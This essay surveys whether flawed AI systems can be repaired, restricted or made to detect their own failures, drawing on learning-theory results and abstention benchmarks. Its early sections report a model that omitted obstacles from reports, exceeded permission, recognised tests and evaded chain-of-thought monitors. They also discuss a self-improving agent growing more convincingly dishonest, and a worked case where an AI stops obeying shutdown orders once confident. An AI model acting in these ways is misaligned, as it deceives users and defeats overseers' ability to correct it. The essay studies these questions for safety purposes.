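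These findings suggest that the repair was incomplete. The highlights compare GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show how much it improved on GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that OpenAI shelved. It may have improved a good deal, because GPT-6.1 Astra did poorly on alignment tests and GPT-6.2 Astra mostly matched GPT-6 Astra. But honest reporting was one of Jain's two concerns, and on at least one measure of it GPT-6.2 Astra was still worse than GPT-6 Astra. The highlights don't show separately whether the new model had stopped exceeding its permission. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends it for users' hardest projects, where an unreported obstacle could do the most damage.

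GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing that it was in a test. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If a model behaves well mainly when it recognizes a test, its developer may release it because of results that don't carry over to ordinary use. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time and the challenges to become harder, and concludes that a new model with the same scores as an old one is a step backward. Scores alone can't show whether this is right, because a model that behaves well generally could score the same as one that does so mainly when it recognizes a test.

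### Repair by the AI's own standards

GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that reaches its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that flaws could remain a reason to withhold AI systems even if the systems eventually become able to repair themselves. Today's AIs cannot rewrite themselves as they please, but it predicts that smarter ones will be able to, and will probably want to because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. But an AI will repair what it considers a flaw, which may differ from what people consider one.

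The page compares this to a serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined, which doesn't necessarily make him kinder and may well make him more dangerous. Some people do grow kinder as they grow wiser, but the page attributes this to motives that people already have and that an AI would lack by default. Even an AI that began with a trait people value, such as something like curiosity, might replace it with a more efficient calculation of how useful new information would be.

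Suppose, for example, that an AI agent seeks its users' approval and has learned that it gets more when it leaves obstacles out of its reports. If it could improve itself, it would have reason to write better code, since users disapprove of the bugs they find. It would have no such reason to make its reports more honest, and it might make them more convincing. Its dishonesty would then be harder to detect, even as its coding improved in the way users wanted.

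This conclusion depends on the AI's initial values. An AI that already treated misleading its users as a flaw would have reason to repair that too. The page argues that an AI without humane values is very unlikely to give itself any, and it also predicts that developers will have great trouble instilling them. Someone who thinks developers can come fairly close to instilling them has less reason to fear self-repair. One advantage of being unable to learn is that a system whose weights never change cannot repair itself in the wrong direction.

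### Would an AI keep doubting itself?

Yudkowsky's idea of *corrigibility* was meant to make an AI safe to correct even if its developers got its goals wrong. A corrigible AI would somehow understand that it may be flawed. It would let people stop or change it, report anything odd, and avoid drastic actions in case its reasons for them came from a flaw. It would doubt its own judgment as a whole, whereas ordinary detection concerns one case at a time. It would therefore stop when told to, even if it had calculated that it was 99.9% likely to be right. Developers would have to get this one property right at the first attempt, but could then find and fix their other mistakes.

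The dispute is over whether the AI would keep doubting itself as it learned more. Suppose an AI starts with a 10% probability that its goals contain a serious mistake, or odds of 1 to 9. Each time people review its work and approve, it treats their approval as twice as likely if its goals are sound as if they are mistaken, so the odds of a mistake halve. Suppose also that obeying an order to stop loses 1 unit of value, while ignoring the order loses 1,000 units if the goals are mistaken and nothing otherwise. The AI should then obey only while the probability of a mistake is above 0.1%. After seven approvals the odds are 1 to 1,152, or just under 0.1%, and the AI no longer has enough doubt to obey.

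But the order to stop is itself evidence that something is wrong. People who think ordinary learning can keep an AI correctable point out that strong evidence can always change a good reasoner's mind. If the AI's beliefs make the order seem nearly impossible, it should look for explanations it hasn't considered, such as a change in what people want. How much this helps depends on how strongly the AI treats the order as evidence that its goals are mistaken. The table shows the probability it would give to having mistaken goals if it considered the order a billion times more likely with mistaken goals than with correct ones, and if it considered the order only ten times more likely.

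| Approvals so far | Before the order | After the order, if a billion times likelier | After the order, if ten times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | Almost 100% | 53% |
| 7 | 0.09% | Almost 100% | 0.9% |
| 12 | 0.003% | Almost 100% | 0.03% |

An AI that takes the order very seriously obeys in every row. One that has learned that people often stop well-functioning systems out of confusion or fear obeys after seven approvals but not after twelve. It might be right about those people. But an AI with flawed goals may also misunderstand why people object, and it would use that misunderstanding to decide how much their objection matters.

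Yudkowsky's version avoids this by giving the AI some doubt about itself that no evidence can remove. This is easy to do in a toy model, but a general-purpose AI would have to become confident about most things without ever becoming confident in its own soundness. Critics reply that it is unreasonable to ask a rational system to defer forever, no matter what it learns. They think an AI that understands human values better than its overseers do should eventually rely on its own understanding. The two sides therefore disagree partly about what they want from an AI, so a proof about learning could not fully settle the dispute.

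Other researchers hope that rough corrigibility would be enough. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, suggested that a nearly corrigible AI would help people find and correct its remaining faults, and so become more corrigible over time. Max Harms proposes building an AI whose only goal is to empower the people it works for, without manipulating them. Both approaches rely on developers noticing and understanding faults. Skeptics answer that training a model not to show a fault may remove only the signs that testers look for. They expect the worst faults to appear only under new conditions, such as when an AI has redesigned parts of itself. But an AI might change gradually, as people often do when they lose a belief, and so be able to notice a problem and report it while people could still act.

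Developers haven't yet tested any of this on an AI that can freely redesign itself, so both sides are reasoning about systems that don't exist. Their dispute is relevant to whether to build an AI that keeps learning and revising itself, but has little to do with a fixed program that reads scans.

### Why a trusted system cannot be completely repaired

Suppose that a regulator finds these worries convincing and sets a strict condition. A developer may release a system only when it never gives a wrong answer and can solve every problem that people can. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that no system can meet this condition if people also trust it. The proof uses exact definitions:

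- A system is *accurate* if every answer it gives is correct. It may abstain by replying "don't know".
- A group of people *trust* a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving that problem too.

The theorem is that no system can have all three properties, and the idea behind it resembles an old kind of puzzle. If someone who never says anything false is asked, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?", they have to stay silent, because both "yes" and "no" would be false. An onlooker who trusts that person can work this out and safely say that the correct answer is "no", which the person who was asked cannot do.

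Panigrahy and Sharan construct a similar problem for an AI system. Call the system A. Its task is to examine a computer program and decide whether the program is "well-behaved", meaning that it eventually stops whatever input it receives. They write a program named after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose famous theorems use the same method. The Gödel program takes two inputs: some program P, and a record T that is supposed to show every step A took when it examined P. Apart from a check on the format of the inputs, it works as follows:

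1. Check that T is a genuine record of A examining P. If it isn't, stop.
2. Check whether the record ends with A judging P to be well-behaved. If it doesn't, stop.
3. Otherwise run P on the inputs P and T, and output something different from whatever P outputs.

If A is accurate, the Gödel program always stops. The two checks finish in limited time, so only step 3 could run forever. The program reaches step 3 only if A has classified P as well-behaved, and since A is accurate, P will stop.

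However, A can never judge the Gödel program to be well-behaved. If it did, there would be a genuine record of that judgment, and someone could give the Gödel program a copy of itself and this record as its inputs. Both checks would succeed, and in step 3 the program would run itself on the same inputs and have to output something different from its own output, which is a contradiction. A can't judge the program to be badly behaved either, because that would be false, so it has to reply "don't know".

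People who trust A can follow the first half of this argument and conclude that the Gödel program always stops, which solves a problem that A cannot solve. Without that trust, they could conclude only that the program stops *if* A is accurate.

A developer could try to fix this gap by training a new version of A to recognize the original Gödel program as well-behaved. But Panigrahy and Sharan point out that the new version, and every later one, would have its own Gödel program that it could not solve.

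Loosening the requirements does not entirely avoid the problem. Panigrahy and Sharan consider a system that is only roughly calibrated, meaning the probability that it answers "halts" must be within 25 percentage points of the true probability that the program halts. If this system always finishes running, it will still always abstain on some program that provably halts at least 99% of the time. Under similar conditions, their theorem also applies to checking whether a program will ever enter a state defined as harmful.

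The argument also has a version for tasks with a time limit. A program can ask A whether the program will stop within a million steps, and stop only if A says it won't. If A gave that answer quickly, the program would stop in time and A would be wrong. An accurate A must therefore abstain unless it spends nearly the whole million steps on the problem. But someone who trusts A can prove in a few lines that the program won't stop in time. Panigrahy and Sharan use this version to show that the same limit applies to deciding whether one point in a very large network can be reached from another.

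### How little this shows about ordinary tasks

The definitions are strict. One wrong answer in a trillion makes a system inaccurate, and one problem that a person can solve but the system can't means it lacks human-level reasoning. The problems in the proofs are also unusual, because each contains a description of the system that has to solve it. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that a system could fail on these problems and still solve a vast number of interesting ones. They suggest, more speculatively, that general-purpose systems might come across self-referential problems in use.

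The theorem doesn't identify any X-ray that a system must misread or decline to read, rule out a car that recognizes every row of cones, or show that any particular fault can't be fixed. An accurate system can abstain on its Gödel program, which need not harm anyone. The theorem also doesn't show that people reason better than machines. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose drew roughly that conclusion from Gödel's work, and critics objected that people can't be certain of their own soundness. Panigrahy and Sharan make the narrower claim that for each accurate and trusted system, there is some problem that people can solve and the system can't.

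The theorem therefore defeats only the most extreme demand in the case for withholding. Most supporters of withholding worry about the errors that real systems make, and the theorem assumes a system that makes none. It also gives some support to their worry about misplaced trust, because it implies that if a company says its system is never wrong, deserves its users' trust and can solve whatever people can solve, at least one of these claims is false.

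Still, withholding a system until its repair is complete could amount to a permanent ban. Such a ban may be right for some systems, but it needs its own defense. Anyone who does not defend a permanent ban has to name a lower standard that the system could meet. For example, a regulator could require that cars enter fewer than one closed lane in a thousand, and the theorem does not rule out meeting that standard.

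## Can a system know where it will fail?

Letting a system decline hard cases or hand them over works only if the system can detect those cases. People who would rather restrict or withhold the system often doubt that it can. Learning theory can show what information a detector needs and whether someone with that information could repair the system instead, but it cannot settle how good any particular detector is.

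### Declining single cases under new conditions

A confidence threshold may stop working after a distribution shift, because a system can be confident about cases unlike any in its training data. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) looked for a guarantee that holds however strange the new cases are. In one of their examples, a system trained on lung scans from before 2019 may miss abnormalities caused by COVID-19.

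They call their guarantee *PQ learning*. P stands for the distribution of training cases, and Q for the distribution of cases the system meets in use. The learner receives training cases with their correct answers and a batch of new cases without answers. It then produces a classifier that may decline individual cases. Let rej(P) be the share of training-like cases that the classifier declines, and err(Q) the share of new cases that it answers wrongly. Whatever P and Q are, the learner must ensure that

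Pr[rej(P) + err(Q) ≤ *ε*] ≥ 1 − *δ*.

In words, the classifier will very probably make few mistakes on new cases and decline few cases of the familiar kind. Given enough examples and reasonable time, the learner must be able to make *ε* and *δ* as small as anyone likes.

Suppose a laboratory wants to predict whether seeds will sprout, and knows only that they sprout within one unbroken range of temperatures.

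| Temperature (°C) | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 27 | 30 | 38 | 45 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training result | no | no | | yes | | yes | | no | |
| New case | | | ? | | ? | | ? | | ? |
| System's answer | | | decline | | yes | | decline | | no |

Suppose seeds sprout only within a single temperature range, and the training seeds sprouted at 25°C and 30°C but not at 15°C or 45°C. Then seeds at 27°C must sprout, and seeds at 50°C can't. The range could begin anywhere between 15°C and 25°C and end anywhere between 30°C and 45°C, so the training results don't determine whether seeds sprout at 20°C or 38°C. If the system declines to answer in those two gaps, it makes no errors, however many new cases fall there.

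The definition limits how often the system declines familiar cases, because nobody can promise that it will seldom decline new ones. If every new seed were at 38°C, it would have to decline them all. Goldwasser and colleagues show, however, that

rej(Q) ≤ rej(P) + |P − Q|,

where |P − Q| measures how far apart the two distributions are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If 30% of a hospital's scans show a new disease and the rest are like the training scans, the distance is 0.3. A system that declines 1% of familiar scans will then decline at most 31% of the hospital's scans.

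Selective risk can be high even when err(Q) is small, because err(Q) is the number of wrong answers divided by all new cases, including those the system declines. If err(Q) is 1% and the system answers only a tenth of the new cases, as many as one in ten of its answers may be wrong.

### Why a detector may need to see many cases at once

A system cannot detect some failures from a single case. Suppose none of the laboratory's 10,000 training seeds sprouted. The temperature range in which seeds do sprout could then lie in any gap between two neighbouring training temperatures. One new seed in such a gap looks ordinary because it is close to training seeds on both sides. But if hundreds of new seeds fall in the same gap, the system should become less confident in its predictions for them.

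Given 10,000 new seeds, the system can decline every gap that contains more than 100 of them and predict "no" everywhere else. If the sprouting range lies in a gap it did not decline, the system makes at most 100 errors, or 1%. Fewer than 100 gaps can contain more than 100 new seeds each, and an average gap accounts for about one ten-thousandth of familiar cases. The system therefore declines at most about 1% of familiar cases, or somewhat more if the crowded gaps are unusually wide. Waymo's alert for dark traffic signals uses the same kind of evidence.

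For more complicated tasks, Goldwasser and colleagues propose an algorithm called Rejectron. It trains an ordinary classifier, then looks for other classifiers that agree with the first on the training cases but disagree with it on many of the new cases. It declines the cases on which they disagree. In a handwriting experiment, the researchers trained a system on lower-case letters and tested it on both lower-case letters and capitals. They used the simplest version of a related algorithm, which decides what to decline without using the training labels. It was highly accurate and declined most of the capitals.

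This protection requires more data. Without a distribution shift, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n* as the number of examples *n* grows. With an arbitrary shift, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√*n*, and the researchers prove that no method can do much better in general. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many examples instead of twice as many. The guarantee also holds only if the correct answer to each case stays the same. If a change in the law makes a previously legal image illegal, the system has no way to detect the change.

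### Accepting or rejecting a whole population

In the model that Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, introduced, the learner makes a single decision about the whole batch. It receives the same information as a PQ learner. It then either accepts the new population and supplies a classifier *h* for it, or rejects the population altogether. If *f* is the correct rule, *TDS learning* requires two things, each with probability at least 1 − *δ*:

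- *Soundness*: if the learner accepts, then Pr[*h*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*)] ≤ *ε* for a case *x* drawn from Q.
- *Completeness*: if Q = P, the learner accepts.

Soundness means that an accepted population will have few errors. Completeness stops the learner from meeting the first condition by rejecting everything.

PQ learning resembles abstention, while TDS learning resembles capability restriction. Given unlabeled scans from a second hospital, a PQ learner would read some and decline others, while a TDS learner would read either all of them or none. This is only an analogy, because a regulator can restrict a system before anyone has collected data from the excluded conditions, and usually describes the boundary in terms an inspector can check, such as "no freeways". A TDS learner needs a sample of the new population, and can reject it without being able to identify what is wrong with it.

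Completeness also doesn't cover populations that differ slightly from the training data, so a TDS learner may reject a hospital whose patients are a little older, even if the system would read their scans well. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, tried to detect only harmful shifts. They adapted Rejectron, which originally handled only yes-or-no questions and needed a training set whose size grew with the square of the number of examples. Their version trains additional classifiers to match the deployed one on its training data and give different answers on the new data. If their answers differ from the deployed classifier's much more often on the new data than on fresh cases similar to the training data, the training data probably don't determine the right answers in the new conditions. The test can detect a shift from as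 few as ten new cases, and could help a hospital decide when to stop using a system and retrain it.

TDS learning can be fast for some distributions of training data. If the data follow a bell curve in every direction, for example, the learner can compare simple statistics of the two populations, such as averages, spreads and correlations, and reject the new population if they differ too much. But guaranteeing good performance on a new population can also be far harder than learning to perform well on the original one. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan prove this for yes-or-no rules in which adding a feature can turn a "no" into a "yes" but never the reverse. With *d* features, ordinary learning takes roughly 2^√*d* steps, whereas any TDS learner needs roughly 2^*d*. For 100 features, ignoring constants and smaller terms, that is about a thousand steps against about 10³⁰.

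### Turning a population test into a test of single cases

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that, if nothing is assumed about the two distributions, rejecting a whole population is about as hard as sorting good cases from bad ones, even though it seems much easier. Any efficient method for one task gives an efficient method for the other, where "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

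One direction is easy, because a PQ learner can be used to judge a population by counting how many of the new cases it declines. If it declines few, the population is accepted and the classifier answers every case, but if it declines many, the population is rejected.

The other direction begins with a TDS learner that has rejected a population. Suppose it accepts 99% of batches of 100 familiar cases but only 59% of batches of 100 new ones. If the familiar cases in a batch are replaced with new ones one at a time, the acceptance rate falls by 40 percentage points over 100 replacements, so at least one replacement must lower it by 0.4 points or more. To test whether a particular case is familiar or new, one can put it in that position, fill the other 99 as before, and see whether the learner accepts the batch. This gives a test for single cases rather than whole batches, though it is only slightly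 more accurate than a coin flip.

The full method strengthens this weak test:

1. Run the TDS learner. If it accepts, use its classifier and decline nothing.
2. If it rejects, build the weak test and use it to sort familiar and new cases into groups.
3. Run the TDS learner again within each group, and keep sorting any group that it rejects.
4. Stop sorting a group when the learner accepts it or when nearly all its cases are of one kind.

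The final classifier handles each case according to its group. If the learner accepted the group, the classifier for that group gives the answer. If the group consists almost entirely of new cases, the system declines to answer. If it consists almost entirely of familiar cases, the system can give any answer, because the group contains so few new cases that wrong answers would hardly affect err(Q).

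The system declines a group only when familiar cases are at most *ε* times as likely to fall into it as new cases. Adding up all the declined groups gives

rej(P) = Σ P(group) ≤ *ε* Σ Q(group) ≤ *ε*,

since the shares of new cases in separate groups can't add up to more than 1. Klivans and colleagues had to use groups because the usual way of strengthening a weak test gives some cases more weight than others. A classifier that does well on the reweighted cases might do badly on the real ones.

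This equivalence is consistent with the earlier argument that a restriction takes less knowledge than a failure detector. The hospital that stopped using its system on scans without a chest tube knew that the system was right on 70% of those scans, because doctors had confirmed the diagnoses. A TDS learner has no correct answers from the new population, and without them judging a population is no easier than judging its members.

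### Why detection is hard even for simple classifiers

Under familiar conditions, a system can easily learn when to sound an alarm that requires certain features to all be present. It starts by assuming that every feature is required, then crosses off any that was absent when the alarm correctly sounded. Learning when to decline is harder, because the system needs a rule that picks out many unfamiliar cases but almost no familiar ones. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) proves that PQ learning, in which the system may decline unfamiliar cases, is as hard as *reliable learning*, in which it must nearly eliminate one type of mistake, such as false alarms.

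Suppose an alarm should sound when any one of several combinations of features is present. A reliable learner could learn this rule by finding a combination that explains many of the alarms and almost never occurs without one, setting those alarms aside, and repeating. Learning such rules efficiently is a long-standing open problem. Reliable learning is therefore at least as hard, and by the 2026 equivalence, so is judging whole populations.

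Detecting where a classifier may fail can require something the classifier itself can't provide. On a clock face, for example, the correct rule might be a straight line through the centre, with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. The training data show "yes" at 3 o'clock and "no" at 9 o'clock, and the new cases are at 12, 3, 6 and 9. The system should answer at 3 and 9 but decline at 12 and 6, where lines that fit the training data could give either answer. But no line through the centre separates 3 and 9 from 12 and 6. Kalai and Kanade, who give an example of this form, solve the problem by considering "yes" and "no" answers separately. If the system would say "yes" at both 3 and 12, a line through the centre can separate those two.

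Rules of this kind, in any number of dimensions, are called halfspaces. They give each feature a weight, add up the weighted features and answer "yes" above some total. Klivans and colleagues show that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient TDS learner exists for halfspaces if the data can have any distribution. This result covers the worst case. Real data often have structure that a detector can use, as the bell-curve example shows, so a detector for X-rays may still be fast and accurate. But someone who claims that a detector works under every possible shift needs an unusually good argument.

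### What changes when the learner can ask for answers

On the clock face, one more label would let the learner answer every question without declining any. If it could request the label for 12 o'clock and received "yes", it could infer that the answer at 6 is "no".

Klivans and colleagues prove that such questions remove the difficulty for halfspaces in general. Before seeing any new cases, the learner may choose arbitrary points and ask for their correct answers. It asks about points scattered at random in all directions and averages them, replacing each "no" point with its opposite. The average points roughly in the direction that separates "yes" from "no", so the learner can answer any case far from the boundary and decline the rest. It then stretches the remaining training cases so that a reasonable share lies far from the boundary, and repeats the process. With *n* features, each round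 deals with at least 1/(4*n*) of the remaining training cases, so for 100 features about 2,100 rounds are enough to leave fewer than 0.5%. With high probability, every answer the finished system gives is right.

The questions help because they teach the learner the rule itself. This largely repairs the system's weaknesses rather than just detecting them, since the system can answer many cases it would otherwise have had to decline. All the questions come before deployment, so they could help even a system that never changes afterwards. But the learner invents the cases it asks about, and some may be impossible to answer. Nobody can diagnose a random arrangement of pixels, and an invented patient may have a combination of age, weight and blood pressure that no living person has.

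When someone has slightly altered an input to make a classifier fail, detecting the alteration is also nearly as hard as classifying the input correctly. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) proves this using a connection to error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits each digit three times, so that 0 becomes 000 and 1 becomes 111, the receiver can detect up to two altered digits but can correct only one. Both abilities depend on how many digits differ between valid messages. Converting a detector into a classifier may take too much computing time to be practical, so detection could still require less computation.

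### Detecting a language model's falsehoods

Whether someone can detect a language model's hallucinations, meaning fluent but false statements, depends heavily on the examples available. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) represents the truth as a set *K* of statements and the model as a set *G* of statements that it can produce. The detector has a list of candidates for *K*, one of which is correct. It receives the true statements one at a time and can check whether the model would produce any given statement. After each example, it outputs a verdict on whether *G* contains a falsehood. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its verdicts are right. Its computing time is unlimited.

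A detector provably exists exactly when true examples would eventually reveal which candidate set of statements is *K*, the set of true ones. Finding out whether a model ever makes a false statement is therefore as hard as identifying *K*, and for most collections of candidate sets, true examples alone aren't enough.

Suppose a hotel numbers its rooms from 1 and has either finitely or infinitely many. A language model generates the claim that every positive whole number has a room, and the detector receives the numbers of real rooms, possibly with repeats. At first the numbers rise in order from 1. If the hotel is infinite, the claim is true, so the detector must at some point guess that there is no falsehood. If it does so at room 50, the numbers then start repeating from 1 to 50. The hotel might have only 50 rooms, so the detector must eventually guess that the claim is false. Room 51 then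 appears, and the numbers start rising again. Continuing this pattern can make the detector switch its guess forever, even though the examples eventually include every room of an infinite hotel.

Detection is possible for some lists. Suppose the true statements are all the multiples of an unknown number. The largest number that divides every example seen so far will eventually equal the unknown number, which is itself one of the examples. The detector can then look for statements by the model that aren't multiples of it. (Karbasi and colleagues offer this list as one where detection is impossible, but by their own theorem it is possible, because the examples identify the truth.)

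The same numbers show why producing true statements can be easier than detecting false ones. After seeing only the number 12, a system can safely produce 24, 36 and 48, because any number that divides 12 also divides those. It can do this without determining which number's multiples are the true statements. But if a model produces every even number, a detector that has seen only 12 can't determine whether the model is right, because the true statements might be all the multiples of 2 or only the multiples of 4.

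Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a system shown only true examples can eventually produce only new true statements, as long as the set of true statements is on a countable list of infinite sets (a list that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on). The system can do this by producing only a very small share of the true statements. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes a later algorithm that covers at least half of them in the long run. The paper also shows that for some larger, uncountable lists, a system can succeed only if it may keep making errors forever, though their share of its output can shrink to zero. These results don't mean that an error-free chatbot is easy to build, because the system in the theorems chooses what to say, whereas a chatbot has to respond to a user's question.

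### Could the same labels repair the model?

Karbasi and colleagues also prove that detection becomes possible for every countable list if the examples include false statements labeled as false. In the hotel, the labels would eventually show the detector that room 51 doesn't exist. The detector simply waits until the labels mark one of the model's statements as false, so it never has to generalize to a statement it hasn't seen. The wait may be extremely long, and the detector can never confirm that it has waited long enough.

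The labels that make detection possible for every countable list of possible truths also make complete repair possible, at least in theory. As the labels arrive, someone can choose the first candidate on the numbered list that fits all of them so far. Each wrong candidate before the true one differs from it on some statement, and the label for that statement will eventually rule the candidate out. Once all the earlier candidates are ruled out, the choice stays correct, and a new system can produce exactly the statements in the chosen set.

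A label that marks an answer wrong is more useful for repair when fewer answers are possible. It reveals the right answer to a yes-or-no question, but eliminates only one option when there are a thousand. Developers still use such labels to train models to avoid answers that people mark as bad.

A developer who can't change a model's weights can still use a detector to get better answers from it. Suppose a model is right on 30% of its independent attempts at a question. With a perfect detector, the developer could ask up to ten times and keep the first right answer, which would succeed 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If the detector also let through a tenth of the wrong answers, the first answer it accepted would be right about 81% of the time. This method fails if the model never produces the right answer, or if it makes the same mistake on every attempt.

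### When checking an answer also corrects it

Computer scientists faced a similar question about ordinary software. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan introduced the *program checker*, which tests whether a program's answer to a particular input is correct without requiring a proof that the whole program is correct. Mori and Itoh's *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers* explains that the checker may run the program on other inputs and must be right with high probability. A project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, distinguishes this from a *self-corrector*, which uses a program that is right on most random inputs to find the right answer to any input.

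A checker alone may not help much in correcting an error. Anyone can check a completed sudoku by looking at its nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. Finding two 7s in the same row proves that the solution is wrong, but it doesn't provide the right one.

For some functions, however, the fact used for checking also gives the correction. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, explains a method by Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld, using the remainder after division. Let *f*(*x*) be the remainder when *x* is divided by 7. Then

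*f*(*x*₁ + *x*₂) = *f*(*x*₁) + *f*(*x*₂), subtracting 7 if the total reaches 7.

The first test of a program that should compute *f* picks many random pairs of numbers and checks whether the program's answers satisfy this equation for each pair. A program that always answers 0 would pass, so a second test checks that adding 1 to the input adds 1 to the remainder.

If the program passes but gives a wrong answer for 100, the error can be corrected by splitting 100 into two random parts, such as 45 and 55. If the program correctly gives their remainders as 3 and 6, these add up to 9, and subtracting 7 leaves 2, the correct remainder for 100. (The actual method chooses the parts from a much larger range and wraps around at its end, so that each part by itself is completely random.) If the program is wrong on at most a fifth of random inputs, the chance that it gets either part wrong is at most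 two-fifths, so the sum is right at least three-fifths of the time. After 101 random splits, a majority of the sums will be right with a probability of about 98%, and more splits can bring this as close to certainty as needed.

The program never changes, and the corrector does not determine whether the original answer was wrong. A system can therefore correct errors without detecting them, and the reverse is also possible. Warmbrand describes similar correctors for multiplication and several other functions. Each uses a simple equation that expresses the answer for one input in terms of the answers for random inputs, and the program must already be right on most of those inputs.

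Most tasks people give AI systems have no such equation. No one can split an X-ray into two random X-rays whose diagnoses add up to the original diagnosis. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) proves a related limit for functions with no structure, where knowing the answers for some inputs reveals nothing about the others. Someone who can only query a corrupted model of such a function cannot repair it more efficiently than by learning the function again from random examples.

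The same language model may make some errors that a developer can correct using its other answers and some that require an outside source. If the model multiplies most random pairs of large numbers correctly, the developer can correct a wrong product by randomly splitting each number into two parts that add up to it, having the model multiply each part of one number by each part of the other, and adding the four products. But if the model gives the wrong birthday for someone, other people's birthdays won't help, so the developer has to find a record of the right one.

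## Do language models act on what they recognise?

Recognising a problem protects people only if it changes what the system does. Suppose a dog's owner tells a language model that the vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. If the model notes in its reasoning that the weight is missing, but then assumes 20 kg and recommends 100 mg, the owner is no safer than if the model hadn't noticed.

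*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests 20 language models on 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some leave out necessary facts or rest on a false premise. Others have no known answer, depend on personal opinion, or concern events after the model's training. The researchers also made more unanswerable questions by deleting the background information from mathematics and science problems. They counted a reply as abstention if it avoided a definite answer, for example by asking for the missing facts.

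Models declined to answer almost every question in one set with no known answers, but almost none in a set of medical questions. Model size made little difference. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters declined about as often, on average, as the version with 8 billion.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, even though working through a problem should make it easier to find what is missing. They did worse even on mathematics and science, which their training had emphasized. Letting one of them reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions, but it abstained about as often as before on one mathematics dataset and less often on another. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results in a similar test, so the 24% figure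 may not hold for other reasoning models.

The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. A user who could read the reasoning would have some warning, but not a reliable one. Counting doubts in the reasoning as abstention also produced more false alarms, particularly from models trained to write "Wait" and criticize their own work. These models express doubt about many questions they can answer.

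### Noticing a flaw and answering anyway

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that five open reasoning models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, recognise when a problem is unanswerable. Their main dataset consists of competition mathematics problems made unanswerable, for example by deleting a key fact or adding an unrealistic condition. They prompted each model to make no extra assumptions, and to reply "I don't know" with a reason if a problem lacked information or had no solution.

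Even with this invitation, the models abstained on only 17% to 54% of the unanswerable problems in the test set. Sometimes a model made up the missing information, as when one invented a $9.99 handling charge to calculate the saving on an appliance advertised on television. In other cases, a model kept reasoning until it ran out of space. Given a calculation with an undefined operation, one model repeatedly wrote that the problem might lack information, but it kept looking for a solution and never reached a conclusion.

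In the first of three tests for recognition, Liu and colleagues interrupted the models' reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half the cases where a model had reasoned without end, it could correctly reply "I don't know" at one of these interruptions. The same happened in a smaller but notable share of the cases where a model had invented an answer.

Since a model might produce "I don't know" by luck, the researchers also asked it at each interruption to explain why the problem was unanswerable. The models often gave the right explanation and later answered the problem anyway. However, this request tells the model that the problem has no answer, so the explanations show only that the models could find the flaw once told there was one, not that they had already noticed it.

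The third test avoids this difficulty. Liu and colleagues used 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems to train probes that predict, from a model's internal activity, whether a problem has an answer. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and most were more than 80% accurate by the end, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal activity therefore contained this information. But a probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so this doesn't show that the models had reached a conclusion and ignored it.

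The models' recognition may also have been only partial. When the researchers interrupted them, models that went on to fail produced "I don't know" less often than models that went on to abstain, and gave it a lower probability when they did. Some of the failures therefore look more like cases where recognition stayed too weak to change the answer than like the knowing errors the paper's title describes.

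### Turning the internal signal into an abstention

If the signal is already in the model, a developer can use it without changing the model's weights. Liu and colleagues ran a probe after each segment of the reasoning. When the probe indicated that a problem was probably unanswerable, the system inserted a warning that information might be missing and an instruction to stop and reply "I don't know" if the reasoning depended on anything undefined or unspecified. The system also ended the reasoning early.

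The table shows the results for the three models for which the paper breaks down the failures.

| Model | Intervention | Abstained | Invented an answer | Never finished | Right on answerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | No | 16.9% | 27.8% | 55.3% | 62.0% |
| | Yes | 60.9% | 15.7% | 23.4% | 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | No | 21.1% | 25.0% | 53.9% | 69.7% |
| | Yes | 73.9% | 14.8% | 11.3% | 67.3% |
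| Qwen3-8B | No | 47.2% | 16.6% | 36.3% | 60.9% |
| | Yes | 75.3% | 12.4% | 12.3% | 61.6% |

Abstention also rose from 37% to 74% in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and from 54% to 78% in Qwen3-14B. Across all five models, accuracy on answerable problems changed by between +0.7 and −2.5 percentage points.

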